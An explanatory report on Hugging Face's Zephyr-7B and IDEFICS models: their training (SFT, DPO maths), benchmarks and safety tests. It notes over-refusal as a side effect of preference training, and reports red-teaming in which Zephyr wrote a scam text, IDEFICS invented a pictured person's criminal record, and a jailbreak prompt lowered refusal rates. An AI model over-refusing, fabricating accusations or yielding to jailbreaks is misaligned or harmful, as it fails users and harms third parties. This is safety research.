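# Hugging Face's Zephyr and IDEFICS models and the HuggingChat service

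## What did Hugging Face release in 2023, and how does a language model become an assistant?

text's sources, if any, and there are none. Sentences are active and in normal order.
- Tone: it keeps the neutral register of a reference report.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Hugging Face is a company that runs an online library of AI models and datasets, which anyone can browse, download from and add to. On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, wrote that the library had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users. As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia still needed regulators' clearance and planned to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging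 Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote in October that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

Most of what the library holds comes from other organisations, but in 2023 Hugging Face made three notable releases of its own. In April it opened HuggingChat, a free website for talking to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In August it released IDEFICS, a family of vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. In October it released Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that learned from preferences supplied by another AI model instead of by people. Hugging Face had itself started out as a chatbot for teenagers, as Intel noted when interviewing the company's chief evangelist, Julien Simon.

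### The teams

Zephyr came from a Hugging Face group called H4, short for "helpful, honest, harmless, huggy". The first three words are the qualities that the AI company Anthropic looks for in an assistant, and the fourth is a play on Hugging Face's name. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and H4 was already planning its data purchases in January or February 2023. In a Stanford CS25 lecture that autumn, *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, team member Nazneen Rajani said the plan was to leave the expensive initial training to others, take an existing open model, and work out how to turn it into something like ChatGPT. The hosts of the podcast Latent Space credit another member, Nathan Lambert, with having "bootstrapped the RLHF team" at Hugging Face.

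The group behind Zephyr was small, though its exact size depends on who is counted. Lewis Tunstall, who led the work with Edward Beeching, said in Humans of AI's *Inside Hugging Face with Lewis Tunstall* that the company, then close to 200 people, worked in autonomous teams of two to four without managers. Yet *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 authors under the H4 name. The list probably includes colleagues who contributed tools and evaluations to a smaller core team. IDEFICS came from a separate multimodal team, which publishes its models under the name HuggingFaceM4.

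### From base model to assistant

A chat model begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, compares a base model with an assistant built on it, using the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. The assistant, Tülu 3 405B, responds as if to a question, naming Bush, giving the dates of his two terms and then stopping.

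Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step towards that behaviour. People write example requests with good responses, and the model trains on them by predicting each response token by token. H4 bought 10,000 such pairs from a data vendor, whose American workers were aged 19 to 62 and included people with PhDs for tasks such as mathematics and code. Rajani said at Stanford CS25 that a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on the purchased pairs did slightly better on most standard accuracy tests than versions trained on much smaller public datasets. It did worse on MT-Bench, a 2023 test of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores the responses from 1 to 10. Training on more than about 4,000 of the pairs did not improve the MT-Bench score further.

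SFT trains a model to copy good responses but doesn't show it bad ones to avoid. Preference data include both, with two or more responses to each prompt, marked to show which is better. In *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics. A rater can pick the first response in seconds, even if they couldn't have written it.

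Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two stages. First, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give every response a numerical score $r$, with higher scores for the responses that raters preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into choices, the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Then the chat model writes fresh responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model so as to maximise

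$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second is a penalty that grows as the chat model, $\pi$, moves away from a frozen copy of the SFT model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the chat model could learn to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

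Almost every part of this was expensive for a team of H4's size, starting with the raters. H4 collected 20,000 dialogues of about four turns each, or some 80,000 prompts. Each week the vendor's workers conversed with the current model and rated its responses, and H4 then retrained the model and gave them the new version. It was unclear, at least at first, how much the ratings meant. In a pilot, Rajani disagreed with most of the vendors' choices, so she had the team rate about 100 examples itself, and the team members disagreed with one another too. She attributed this to the models of early 2023, which were so poor that choosing between two of their responses was often arbitrary. H4 also needed permission to release the data it had paid for. *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, an essay from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes "many, many hours" of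 planning and negotiation over this, which a laboratory that did not want to publish its data would not need.

RLHF also requires a lot of computing. It needs a reward model as well as a chat model, and the chat model has to generate new text throughout training, one token at a time, before each round of scoring. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call the procedure "complex and often unstable" in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when their paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools, and most open models called "aligned" had only been through SFT.

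### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model or sampling during training. DPO does not reduce the cost of hiring human raters. Hugging Face avoided that cost for Zephyr by using scores from GPT-4.

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective above has an exact solution: take the probability that the reference model gives to each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

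$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to work out. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and since both responses answer the same prompt, $Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels. The reward model drops out too, because the formula expresses the reward through the chat model's own probabilities. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small, and for one pair of responses it is

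$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response marked as better (the "winner") and $y_l$ the one marked as worse (the "loser").
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$, found by multiplying together the probabilities of its tokens.
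- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model, gives to the same response.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\sigma$ the squeezing function defined earlier.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant, chosen in advance, that governs how far the model may move from the reference.

The quantity inside the large brackets, including $\beta$, measures how much more the model favours the better response than it did before training.

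Zephyr was trained with $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms and the margin are 0, and the loss is $-\log\tfrac12 = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If training then raises the log-probability of the better response by 5 units and lowers that of the worse one by 15, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$, and the loss falls to about 0.127. A gain of 5 units makes a response roughly 148 times as probable as before, but the change per token is small in a long text. In a response of 200 tokens, a loss of 15 units makes each token about 7 per cent less likely on average.

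As training goes on, pairs that the model already ranks correctly matter less. A pair's effect on the model's parameters is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start of the example and about 0.12 at the end. A pair with a margin of −2 would have a weight of 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. The constant $\beta$ determines how quickly the weight falls as the gap between the two responses grows. At 0.1, a margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 units. At 0.5, it would require a gap of only 4, so the model would stay closer to its reference.

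The loss depends only on the gap. If the better response lost 5 units and the worse one lost 25, the margin would again be 2 and the loss again 0.127, even though the model would be less likely to produce the better response than before training. Lambert cites a real training run of the Olmo 1B model in which the gap widened while the probability of the chosen responses gradually fell.

Researchers still disagree about how much quality DPO gives up for its simplicity. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF did, and it matched or beat RLHF at summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert later estimated that DPO achieves about 80 per cent or more of the final performance. He thinks reinforcement learning generally does better, but calls the evidence mixed. For a group without the machinery for RLHF,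 80 per cent of the performance at a small fraction of the cost was clearly worthwhile, but adoption took months because people first had to find suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the model). Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the wide use of DPO from Zephyr's release in October 2023, with Meta's Llama 3 Instruct among the models that followed. That order of events is not in doubt, though Lambert is one of Zephyr's authors and so not a neutral judge of its influence.

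### Two meanings of "aligned"

The DPO loss and the RLHF objective both favor responses that human or machine raters marked as better, and neither refers to harm. If a prompt asks for help planning a robbery, training makes either refusals or thorough plans more likely, depending on which the raters marked as better.

People who build chat models use "aligned" to mean either that a model does what its user asks or that it declines to do harm. A model can do one without the other, and a strong emphasis on avoiding harm can make it worse at doing what users ask. Lambert lists over-refusal among the known side effects of preference training and gives the example of a model that will not explain how to kill a Linux process, which is a routine way to stop a program.

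OpenAI's published guidelines told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when they conflicted. H4 reversed this order in the instructions it wrote for its own raters. Rajani explained at Stanford CS25 that H4's models were still weak and the team wanted to make them capable before working on harmlessness. This attitude was common at the time. According to Interconnects, the open-source community racing to reproduce ChatGPT valued safety and preventing harm less than companies did. Tunstall and colleagues aimed to make Zephyr respond as its user wants, which they call "intent alignment". They state that their work does not consider whether the model produces harmful outputs or gives illegal advice.

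## How was Zephyr-7B trained, and what did its makers leave out?

H4 built Zephyr on Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral AI. Tunstall and colleagues considered it the best base model of its size. Training had two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then direct preference optimization (DPO), and both used OpenAI's models in place of human writers and raters. GPT-3.5 wrote the example conversations for SFT, and GPT-4 scored the responses used for DPO. Engineers call this distillation and the stronger model the teacher. Each run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips.

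### The recipe

The example conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset that the makers of IDEFICS also used. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), most of them at Tsinghua University, designed it to need no questions from human users, and GPT-3.5 Turbo generated its 1.47 million dialogues. When H4 first trained on all of them, the model got capital letters wrong and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals, which were wrong in about 5 per cent of the data, and wrote filters to keep helpful replies and remove the stock ones. This left about 200,000 dialogues, and H4 trained the final model on them in a single pass.

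The preference data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses to each. The responses came from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 5, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback*. H4 averaged the ratings for each response, labeled the highest-rated one as better, and picked one of the other three at random as the worse. The team did this for variety and because always using the lowest-rated response would have made the comparisons easier. Random selection probably also produced some pairs in which the "worse" response was nearly as good. H4 trained the model on the pairs three times, at a peak learning rate 40 times lower than in the SFT stage.

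OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to build competitors. By 2026 the United States and China were in dispute over distillation, which Chinese officials defended as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

### Scores

In October 2023, Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, higher than the 6.86 of Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. An earlier version of Zephyr, released as "alpha", had scored 6.88.

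The win over Llama did not extend to the other main tests. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. Zephyr won 90.60 per cent of these comparisons and Llama 92.66, a gap of about two standard errors. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, Zephyr got 61.44 per cent and Llama 69.83. Zephyr was also weak at mathematics and code. It solved under 13 per cent of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, according to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card.

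Zephyr clearly beat Llama on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but its score is probably inflated. Lambert warned in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that UltraFeedback contains prompts from the test.

GPT-4 both supplied the preferences used to train Zephyr and judged its answers on the two chat tests, which Tunstall and colleagues name as the main limitation of their study. GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as Zephyr was, and long answers that may be wrong. Zephyr's answers were long. When Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it at the Allen Institute for AI for *Camels in a Changing Climate*, its AlpacaEval answers were about two and a half times as long as GPT-4's. They confirmed the MT-Bench score, at 7.35, but measured only 86.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, slightly below the smallest Llama 2 Chat model.

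A later version of AlpacaEval compares models with a much stronger opponent and can correct for response length. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a length-corrected win rate of 13.2 per cent for Zephyr and 14.7 for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Zephyr scored 7.02 in their MT-Bench run, which would cut its lead over Llama from about half a point to 0.16.

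H4 also tested how much each stage of training contributed, by training Mistral 7B in four ways with a single pass of DPO where it was used:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, % (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 (1.63) |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 (1.23) |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54 (1.44) |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 (1.22) |

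DPO alone failed partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation. When asked about overtaking someone in a race, it answered correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

Tunstall and colleagues overstate the case for adding DPO after SFT. They describe a large increase on both tests, but the AlpacaEval gain is 0.42 points, well within the error. The MT-Bench gain is 0.36, with no error given, and outside measurements of the finished Zephyr differ by nearly that much. They also say that the extra round of SFT had no impact, but both scores fell, AlpacaEval by 7 points. This is some evidence for DPO, since the same dataset helped more, or at least did less damage, when the model was trained to prefer good responses to worse ones than when it was trained only to copy the good ones.

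### Reading the training log

Hugging Face published measurements taken every 100 steps during DPO, on pairs held out from training. They include a "reward" for each kind of response, which is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since DPO began. At the end, the average reward was −4.52 for the better responses and −8.32 for the worse ones. Dividing by $\beta = 0.1$ gives drops of about 45 and 83 units of log-probability. Zephyr had therefore become less likely to write the responses that GPT-4 preferred. By DPO's measure this is still a success, because the other responses fell further. In a response of 300 tokens, a drop of 45 units would make each token about 14 per cent less likely on average.

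The held-out loss starts at 0.693 for a model that has learned nothing. It fell to 0.496 by step 400, about a fifth of the way through the first pass. It then drifted upwards and finished at 0.75, worse than before training, even though the model ranked 78 per cent of the pairs correctly.

The two figures are compatible because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 4 adds about 4.02 to the total, compared with about 0.02 for a pair it ranks correctly by the same margin, so one such mistake outweighs many correct rankings. By the end of training, the model's margins were large, but it ranked about a fifth of the pairs wrongly. Its accuracy had been 80 per cent at step 400, so there is no sign that the remaining training improved its ranking. Every accuracy in the log is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the team's software computed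 it on only 64 pairs, with an error of about 5 percentage points.

The loss on the training pairs dropped from about 0.5 to below 0.1 as the second pass began, and to around 0.01 in the third, because the model was memorising the pairs. Tunstall and colleagues were surprised that this did no harm. The best MT-Bench score came after all three passes, whereas the usual practice of stopping where the held-out loss was lowest would have ended training at step 400. However, if the SFT stage lasted for more than one pass, longer DPO training made the chat scores worse.

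Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". This is harmless if the lost probability moves to equally good responses. But when they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", in experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so making "Never" less likely also makes "No" less likely. Training reinforces the difference between the two representations, which has little to do with the words' shared meaning, and an opposite word can happen to match that difference better.

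The same thing can happen with whole responses. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Zephyr's log records how much probability the preferred responses lost, but not which responses gained it. The rise in MT-Bench scores suggests that most of it went to responses GPT-4 would rate at least as highly. That is reassuring about helpfulness, but MT-Bench is a poor measure of how a model handles harmful requests.

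### The missing safety training

The filter on UltraChat was aimed at empty phrases, but it probably also removed examples of refusals, because GPT-3.5 opens many refusals with the same sort of disclaimer. In the paper, Hugging Face presents the discarded replies as an annoyance. It is franker on the model card, where it writes that removing the "in-built alignment" of the datasets raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. The card gives no figure for the gain.

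No later step in training restored those examples. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper on UltraFeedback's labels, GPT-4's ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. None of these directly measures whether a response could hurt someone. The version of the data used for DPO then reduces the ratings to a single preference for each pair of responses, so where helpfulness and safety conflict, the label has to favor one over the other.

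Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed safety and left it to future work, saying that suitable training data are harder to produce by distillation. In an example in their appendix, both the SFT model and the finished Zephyr wrote a scam text message when asked, though Zephyr added a note that the message was fake and for educational purposes. The researchers thought that including red-teaming examples (prompts designed to draw out harmful output) in the DPO stage would probably help.

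In an outside test, Ivison and colleagues gave Zephyr prompts written to elicit hateful text, and a classifier labelled 64 per cent of its responses toxic, against 0 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 Chat. UltraFeedback, Zephyr's preference data, is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, because training on it reduced the rate for their own 7-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, from 7 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The cause is more probably Zephyr's base model or its filtered SFT data, though no experiment separates the two.

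An earlier version of Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β* said that the model "should only be used for educational and research purposes". The current version drops this restriction but keeps the warning about problematic text. The restriction had little force anyway, because both versions list the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

### Adding the refusals back

H4 returned to the question a few months later. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment with an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. H4 had Mistral 7B Instruct answer prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, criticise each answer and then revise it. The team used half of the results as SFT examples and the other half as preference pairs, with the revision marked as better than the original answer.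 It then trained a new model on this material and the kind of data used for Zephyr.

The new model avoided an undesirable answer on all ten harmful or dubious prompts, while a baseline trained without the constitutional data did so on five. When the team added a well-known prompt meant to get models to ignore their restrictions, the new model's score fell to five and the baseline's to one. Ten prompts are very few, and the team itself called this a "vibes based evaluation". Still, a model trained only with SFT did exactly as well as one also trained with DPO, so the gain in refusals seems to have come from the SFT examples, not the preference training.

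The experiment also bears on the trade-off described on Zephyr's card. H4 had used MT-Bench to justify removing the old refusals, but adding new ones did not significantly lower performance on that benchmark. Adding 15 per cent of the constitutional dataset to the full UltraChat data raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and Hugging Face found no significant loss of helpfulness after DPO. The team suspected that the score rose because the model was imitating Mistral 7B Instruct, which is itself a strong model. MT-Bench also does not detect whether a model refuses reasonable requests.

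H4 tried a second constitution, which asked for sarcastic refusals in the style of xAI's assistant Grok. The model trained on it resisted the same attack in nine cases out of ten, but the team found it too snarky after DPO and recommended the SFT version.

### What others did with Zephyr

Hugging Face published the code and settings as *The Alignment Handbook*, a collection of recipes for training on human and AI preferences. *H4 Alignment Handbook* shows that Hugging Face added reproductions of Zephyr from both stages of training in January 2024, including versions made with a method that saves computing resources by updating only a small set of added parameters. The intermediate models were especially useful to researchers, who could compare them with the final models to study what preference training changed. Zheng and colleagues note that this is impossible with Llama, Gemma and Qwen,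 whose makers released the final chat models without the SFT versions that came before. Zephyr's checkpoints became a common choice for controlled experiments.

Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether the recipe would work on much larger models. Within weeks, Ivison and colleagues, who included Lambert, answered the question by applying Zephyr's DPO settings to Tülu 2 at up to 70 billion parameters. Training remained stable, and the largest model's AlpacaEval score rose from 86.6 to 95.1 per cent and its MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. At 7 billion parameters, AlpacaEval rose by 11 points but MT-Bench did not improve, so the two tests again gave different results for DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model's answers also became about 40 per cent longer, and after training on preference data that were mostly in English, its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6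 to 35.8.

Zephyr's lack of safety training made it a convenient subject for safety research. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, along with a method for removing such knowledge from a model. The method changes the model's internal activity on hazardous texts to resemble that of a model unfamiliar with the subject, while keeping its activity on ordinary texts steady. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to withhold it. After the removal, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent on the biology questions and from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, and its MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 7.20. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a newer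 removal method on Zephyr, three years after the model's release.

Zephyr's recipe has become one part of a longer process. Lambert describes 2024 as the year DPO dominated open models. In 2025 attention moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so no human or AI judge is needed. By 2026 the focus was on training models to act as agents over many steps. DPO is still used as a stage in larger recipes, including that of the Olmo 3 models. Much of the preference data that people once supplied now comes from AI.

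Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, also question the order of these stages, citing Zephyr as one example of preference training on a compact, distilled model. They argue that distillation tends to discard rare behaviours, and that DPO then holds the model close to a reference that hardly ever produces them. They recommend aligning a large model first and then distilling it. Their experiments used simulated data and the small SmolLM2 models, so it is unknown how much the problem affected Zephyr. Their approach also requires aligning a large model to get a small one, which would have removed much of the recipe's appeal to a team like H4.

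Keeping up also takes more compute now. Lambert reports that the reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs. That is about 150,000 GPU-hours, compared with at most 64 for a typical Zephyr run.

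## How was IDEFICS built, and what did tests of it find?

IDEFICS took more work to build than Zephyr, which trained in only hours because it started from a model that Mistral AI had already trained and released. The IDEFICS team wanted an open version of Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter vision-language model that DeepMind described in 2022. Flamingo takes prompts that alternate images and text, and it can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. DeepMind released neither the model nor its training data. The Hugging Face researchers noted in *OBELICS* (2023), the paper on their own dataset, that DeepMind had also disclosed little about how it collected and filtered the 43 million web pages it used.

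### An open dataset

Most public image datasets at the time paired single images with their alt-text, the short and often ungrammatical description that a web page includes for people who cannot see the image. Flamingo also learned from whole web pages, with images left in place between the paragraphs, and the Hugging Face team built an open collection of such pages, called OBELICS. To test whether whole pages helped, the team trained 9-billion-parameter models on pages alone, on pairs alone and on a mixture. The model trained on pages alone needed about a tenth as many images as the one trained on pairs alone to reach the same average score. The model trained on pairs was slightly better at captioning, but got worse at answering questions about images as training went on.

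The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in 25 snapshots dating from February 2020 to early 2023. The team cut them down in stages:

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extract the main text and drop the worst pages | 41.2 billion |
| Keep English only; remove duplicates and text unlikely to be human-written | 1.1 billion |
| Download the images; remove tiny images, logos, spam and poor text | 365 million |
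| Remove opted-out images, pornography and further duplicates | 141 million |

The finished dataset has 353 million images and 115 billion tokens of text.

The team used a service from a company called Spawning to find and remove images whose creators had opted out of AI training. These made up 0.047 per cent of the images, or roughly 660,000 of the 1.4 billion left at that point. The share is probably so small because creators had to know about the opt-out scheme to use it. The researchers wrote that asking everyone for explicit consent would have been prohibitive.

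To filter out pornography, the team used an open-source classifier and deleted any page with an image it flagged, about 1 per cent of the total. The classifier often mistook ordinary portraits of women, but not of men, for pornography, and it misjudged people of colour more often. The team therefore chose a threshold that kept false alarms low but let more pornography through. The researchers found no pornographic images in 250 pages they checked by hand, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a rate of around 1 per cent, or more than a million pages. Their topic map of the dataset contained a cluster of pornographic film descriptions with images, and Hugging Face warns that IDEFICS can produce similar text.

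### Joining a vision encoder to LLaMA

IDEFICS combines two finished networks. LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter language model from Meta, handles the text, and a vision encoder with 630 million parameters turns images into vectors (lists of numbers). The team froze both, so that training left their parameters unchanged, and trained about 14 billion new parameters to connect them. An image goes through three steps:

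1. The vision encoder divides the image, which is 224 pixels on a side, into 256 square patches and produces a vector for each.
2. A resampler condenses these into 64 vectors. It starts from 64 learned queries, and each query gathers its own weighted mixture of the patch vectors.
3. New cross-attention blocks, one for every four layers of LLaMA, mix the 64 vectors into the text.

In a cross-attention block, the vector $h$ that represents a token of text picks up information from the image. Leaving out some details, the update is

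$$h' = h + g\sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j=1}^{64} e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

The block computes a query $q$ from $h$, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each image vector. The query has $d$ entries, and $g$ is a learned gate that controls how much image information is added. The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so the token receives a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys best match its query. The new parameters are trained on the usual objective of predicting the next token of text. OBELICS supplied 74 per cent of the training tokens, and the rest came from Wikipedia pages and image-text pairs.

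Training the largest IDEFICS took 512 A100 chips about 28 days, according to Hugging Face's *IDEFICS* model card. The *OBELICS* paper gives about 14 days for both model sizes, but that figure probably applies only to the 9-billion-parameter version, for which the card lists 350 hours. The large model's 28-day run used about 344,000 GPU-hours, more than 5,000 times as many as a typical Zephyr run. The team spent another 685,000 GPU-hours on preliminary experiments, using the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. Three times during the main run, the loss jumped and did not recover, and the team had to restart from an earlier checkpoint with the data reshuffled.

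Hugging Face describes IDEFICS as on par with Flamingo, which is true of some tasks. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, IDEFICS scored 65.9 per cent on VQAv2, a test of questions about images, and Flamingo scored 67.6. On Flickr30k, which compares generated captions with human ones, IDEFICS scored 81.1 and Flamingo 75.4. But on HatefulMemes, a test of telling hateful memes from harmless ones, IDEFICS scored 52.5 and Flamingo 70.0, where guessing would score 50. The solved examples raised Flamingo's score on that test from 46.4 and lowered IDEFICS's from 60.6.

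IDEFICS matched or beat Flamingo on four of the eight tasks in the paper. One of the four is captioning images from the COCO dataset. IDEFICS's training data included COCO, so Hugging Face warns that those scores are not directly comparable. Flamingo, in turn, had the advantage of training on larger images, 320 pixels on a side. The small IDEFICS model was behind the Flamingo model of its size but slightly ahead of OpenFlamingo, another group's reproduction of Flamingo, by an aggregate score of 56.5 to 55.8.

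### Instruction tuning without preferences

Hugging Face also released instruct versions of these base models, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The team unfroze all the parameters for this stage. About 64 per cent of the training mixture was instruction data, and the rest was more of the original training material. UltraChat made up 29.1 per cent of the mixture, so nearly half of the instruction data was text-only conversation.

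Hugging Face acknowledges on the card that all the instruction datasets were made with ChatGPT or GPT-4 in some way. IDEFICS-instruct was therefore trained by distillation, two months before Zephyr. The card lists all 1.5 million UltraChat dialogues and mentions no filter like the one H4 later used to remove stock phrases, so IDEFICS probably learned from many disclaimers and refusals that were filtered out of Zephyr's training data.

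Instruction tuning had mixed effects on the test scores. Without solved examples, the large model's VQAv2 score fell from 60.0 to 37.4 per cent. With four examples it rose from 63.6 to 67.5, so the tuned model could still answer the questions and had probably only stopped using the expected answer format. The small model improved both with and without examples. The team used MMBench, a general test of vision-language ability, to decide when to stop training.

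### Red-teaming and the bias test

Hugging Face's red-teamers varied both the images and the text of their prompts. When they asked the instruct model to rank two pictured people by trustworthiness, it replied that it could not judge this from appearance, and it usually declined such requests. With enough trials, though, the team got harmful output. When they asked for two paragraphs about a pictured person's criminal history, the model invented charges of assault, drug possession and illegal possession of a firearm.

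Hugging Face describes no training aimed at refusals, so the model probably learned to refuse from examples written by ChatGPT, though no experiment has tested this. The card also doesn't include a refusal rate or the number of attempts, so we can't say how IDEFICS compares with Zephyr. When the model invented a criminal record, it did what its user had asked, so this was a failure to refuse rather than of intent alignment.

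The model also failed in ways unrelated to refusing requests. When given a picture of Donald Trump and asked who the 46th US president was, it named Trump instead of Joe Biden. It also diagnosed a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, although Hugging Face strongly discourages medical use without adaptation and evaluation.

In a second test, the researchers looked for differences by gender and ethnicity in the instruct models' responses. They showed the models portraits and asked them to describe each person's appearance, then write a résumé, a dating profile or the opening of a news article about the person's recent arrest. Some portraits came from FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs labelled with seven racial groups. The others were synthetic images generated from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender and placed the person "at work". The researchers gave each word in a response more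 weight the more often it appeared there and the fewer other responses contained it. They then averaged the weights for each group and looked for the words whose averages varied most between groups.

In the arrest articles for FairFace photographs, the word "theft" was more strongly associated with East Asian, Indian, Black and Southeast Asian people than with White and Middle Eastern people. In the résumés, "financial", "development", "product" and "software" appeared more often for men. The team also ran the responses through a toxicity classifier, which flagged very few. Most of those were harmless, including a description of someone in a T-shirt with a swear word on it. This is weak reassurance, because such a classifier detects offensive language, and an article can falsely link someone to a theft without using any.

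Comparing averages can expose a pattern that no single response would reveal, as the "theft" result shows. But the card does not give the size of the difference or a margin of error. Word counts also ignore context, so an article about a person cleared of theft counts the same as one about a person charged with it. The image generator may have given different groups different clothes and workplaces in the synthetic portraits, which would mean some of the bias came from the pictures. The arrest prompt also asks the model to make up an accusation about the person shown. A cautious model might refuse, but the researchers measured word use, not how often it refused.

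The clearest sign of a problem comes from a simpler test, in which the team had the models classify FairFace photographs by gender, race and age, and computed how much accuracy varied between combinations of race and gender. In race classification, the large model's average accuracy barely changed with instruction tuning, from 64.1 to 63.4 per cent, but Hugging Face reports that the standard deviation between groups rose from 16.1 to 25.6 points. If half the groups were one standard deviation above the average and half were one below, their accuracies would have gone from 80 and 48 per cent to 89 and 38. For the small model, the standard deviation rose from 13.0 to 22.2 points, even though its average improved. The standard deviation in gender classification also rose, from 1.0 to 2.4 points for the large model and from 2.2 to 6.3 for the small one.

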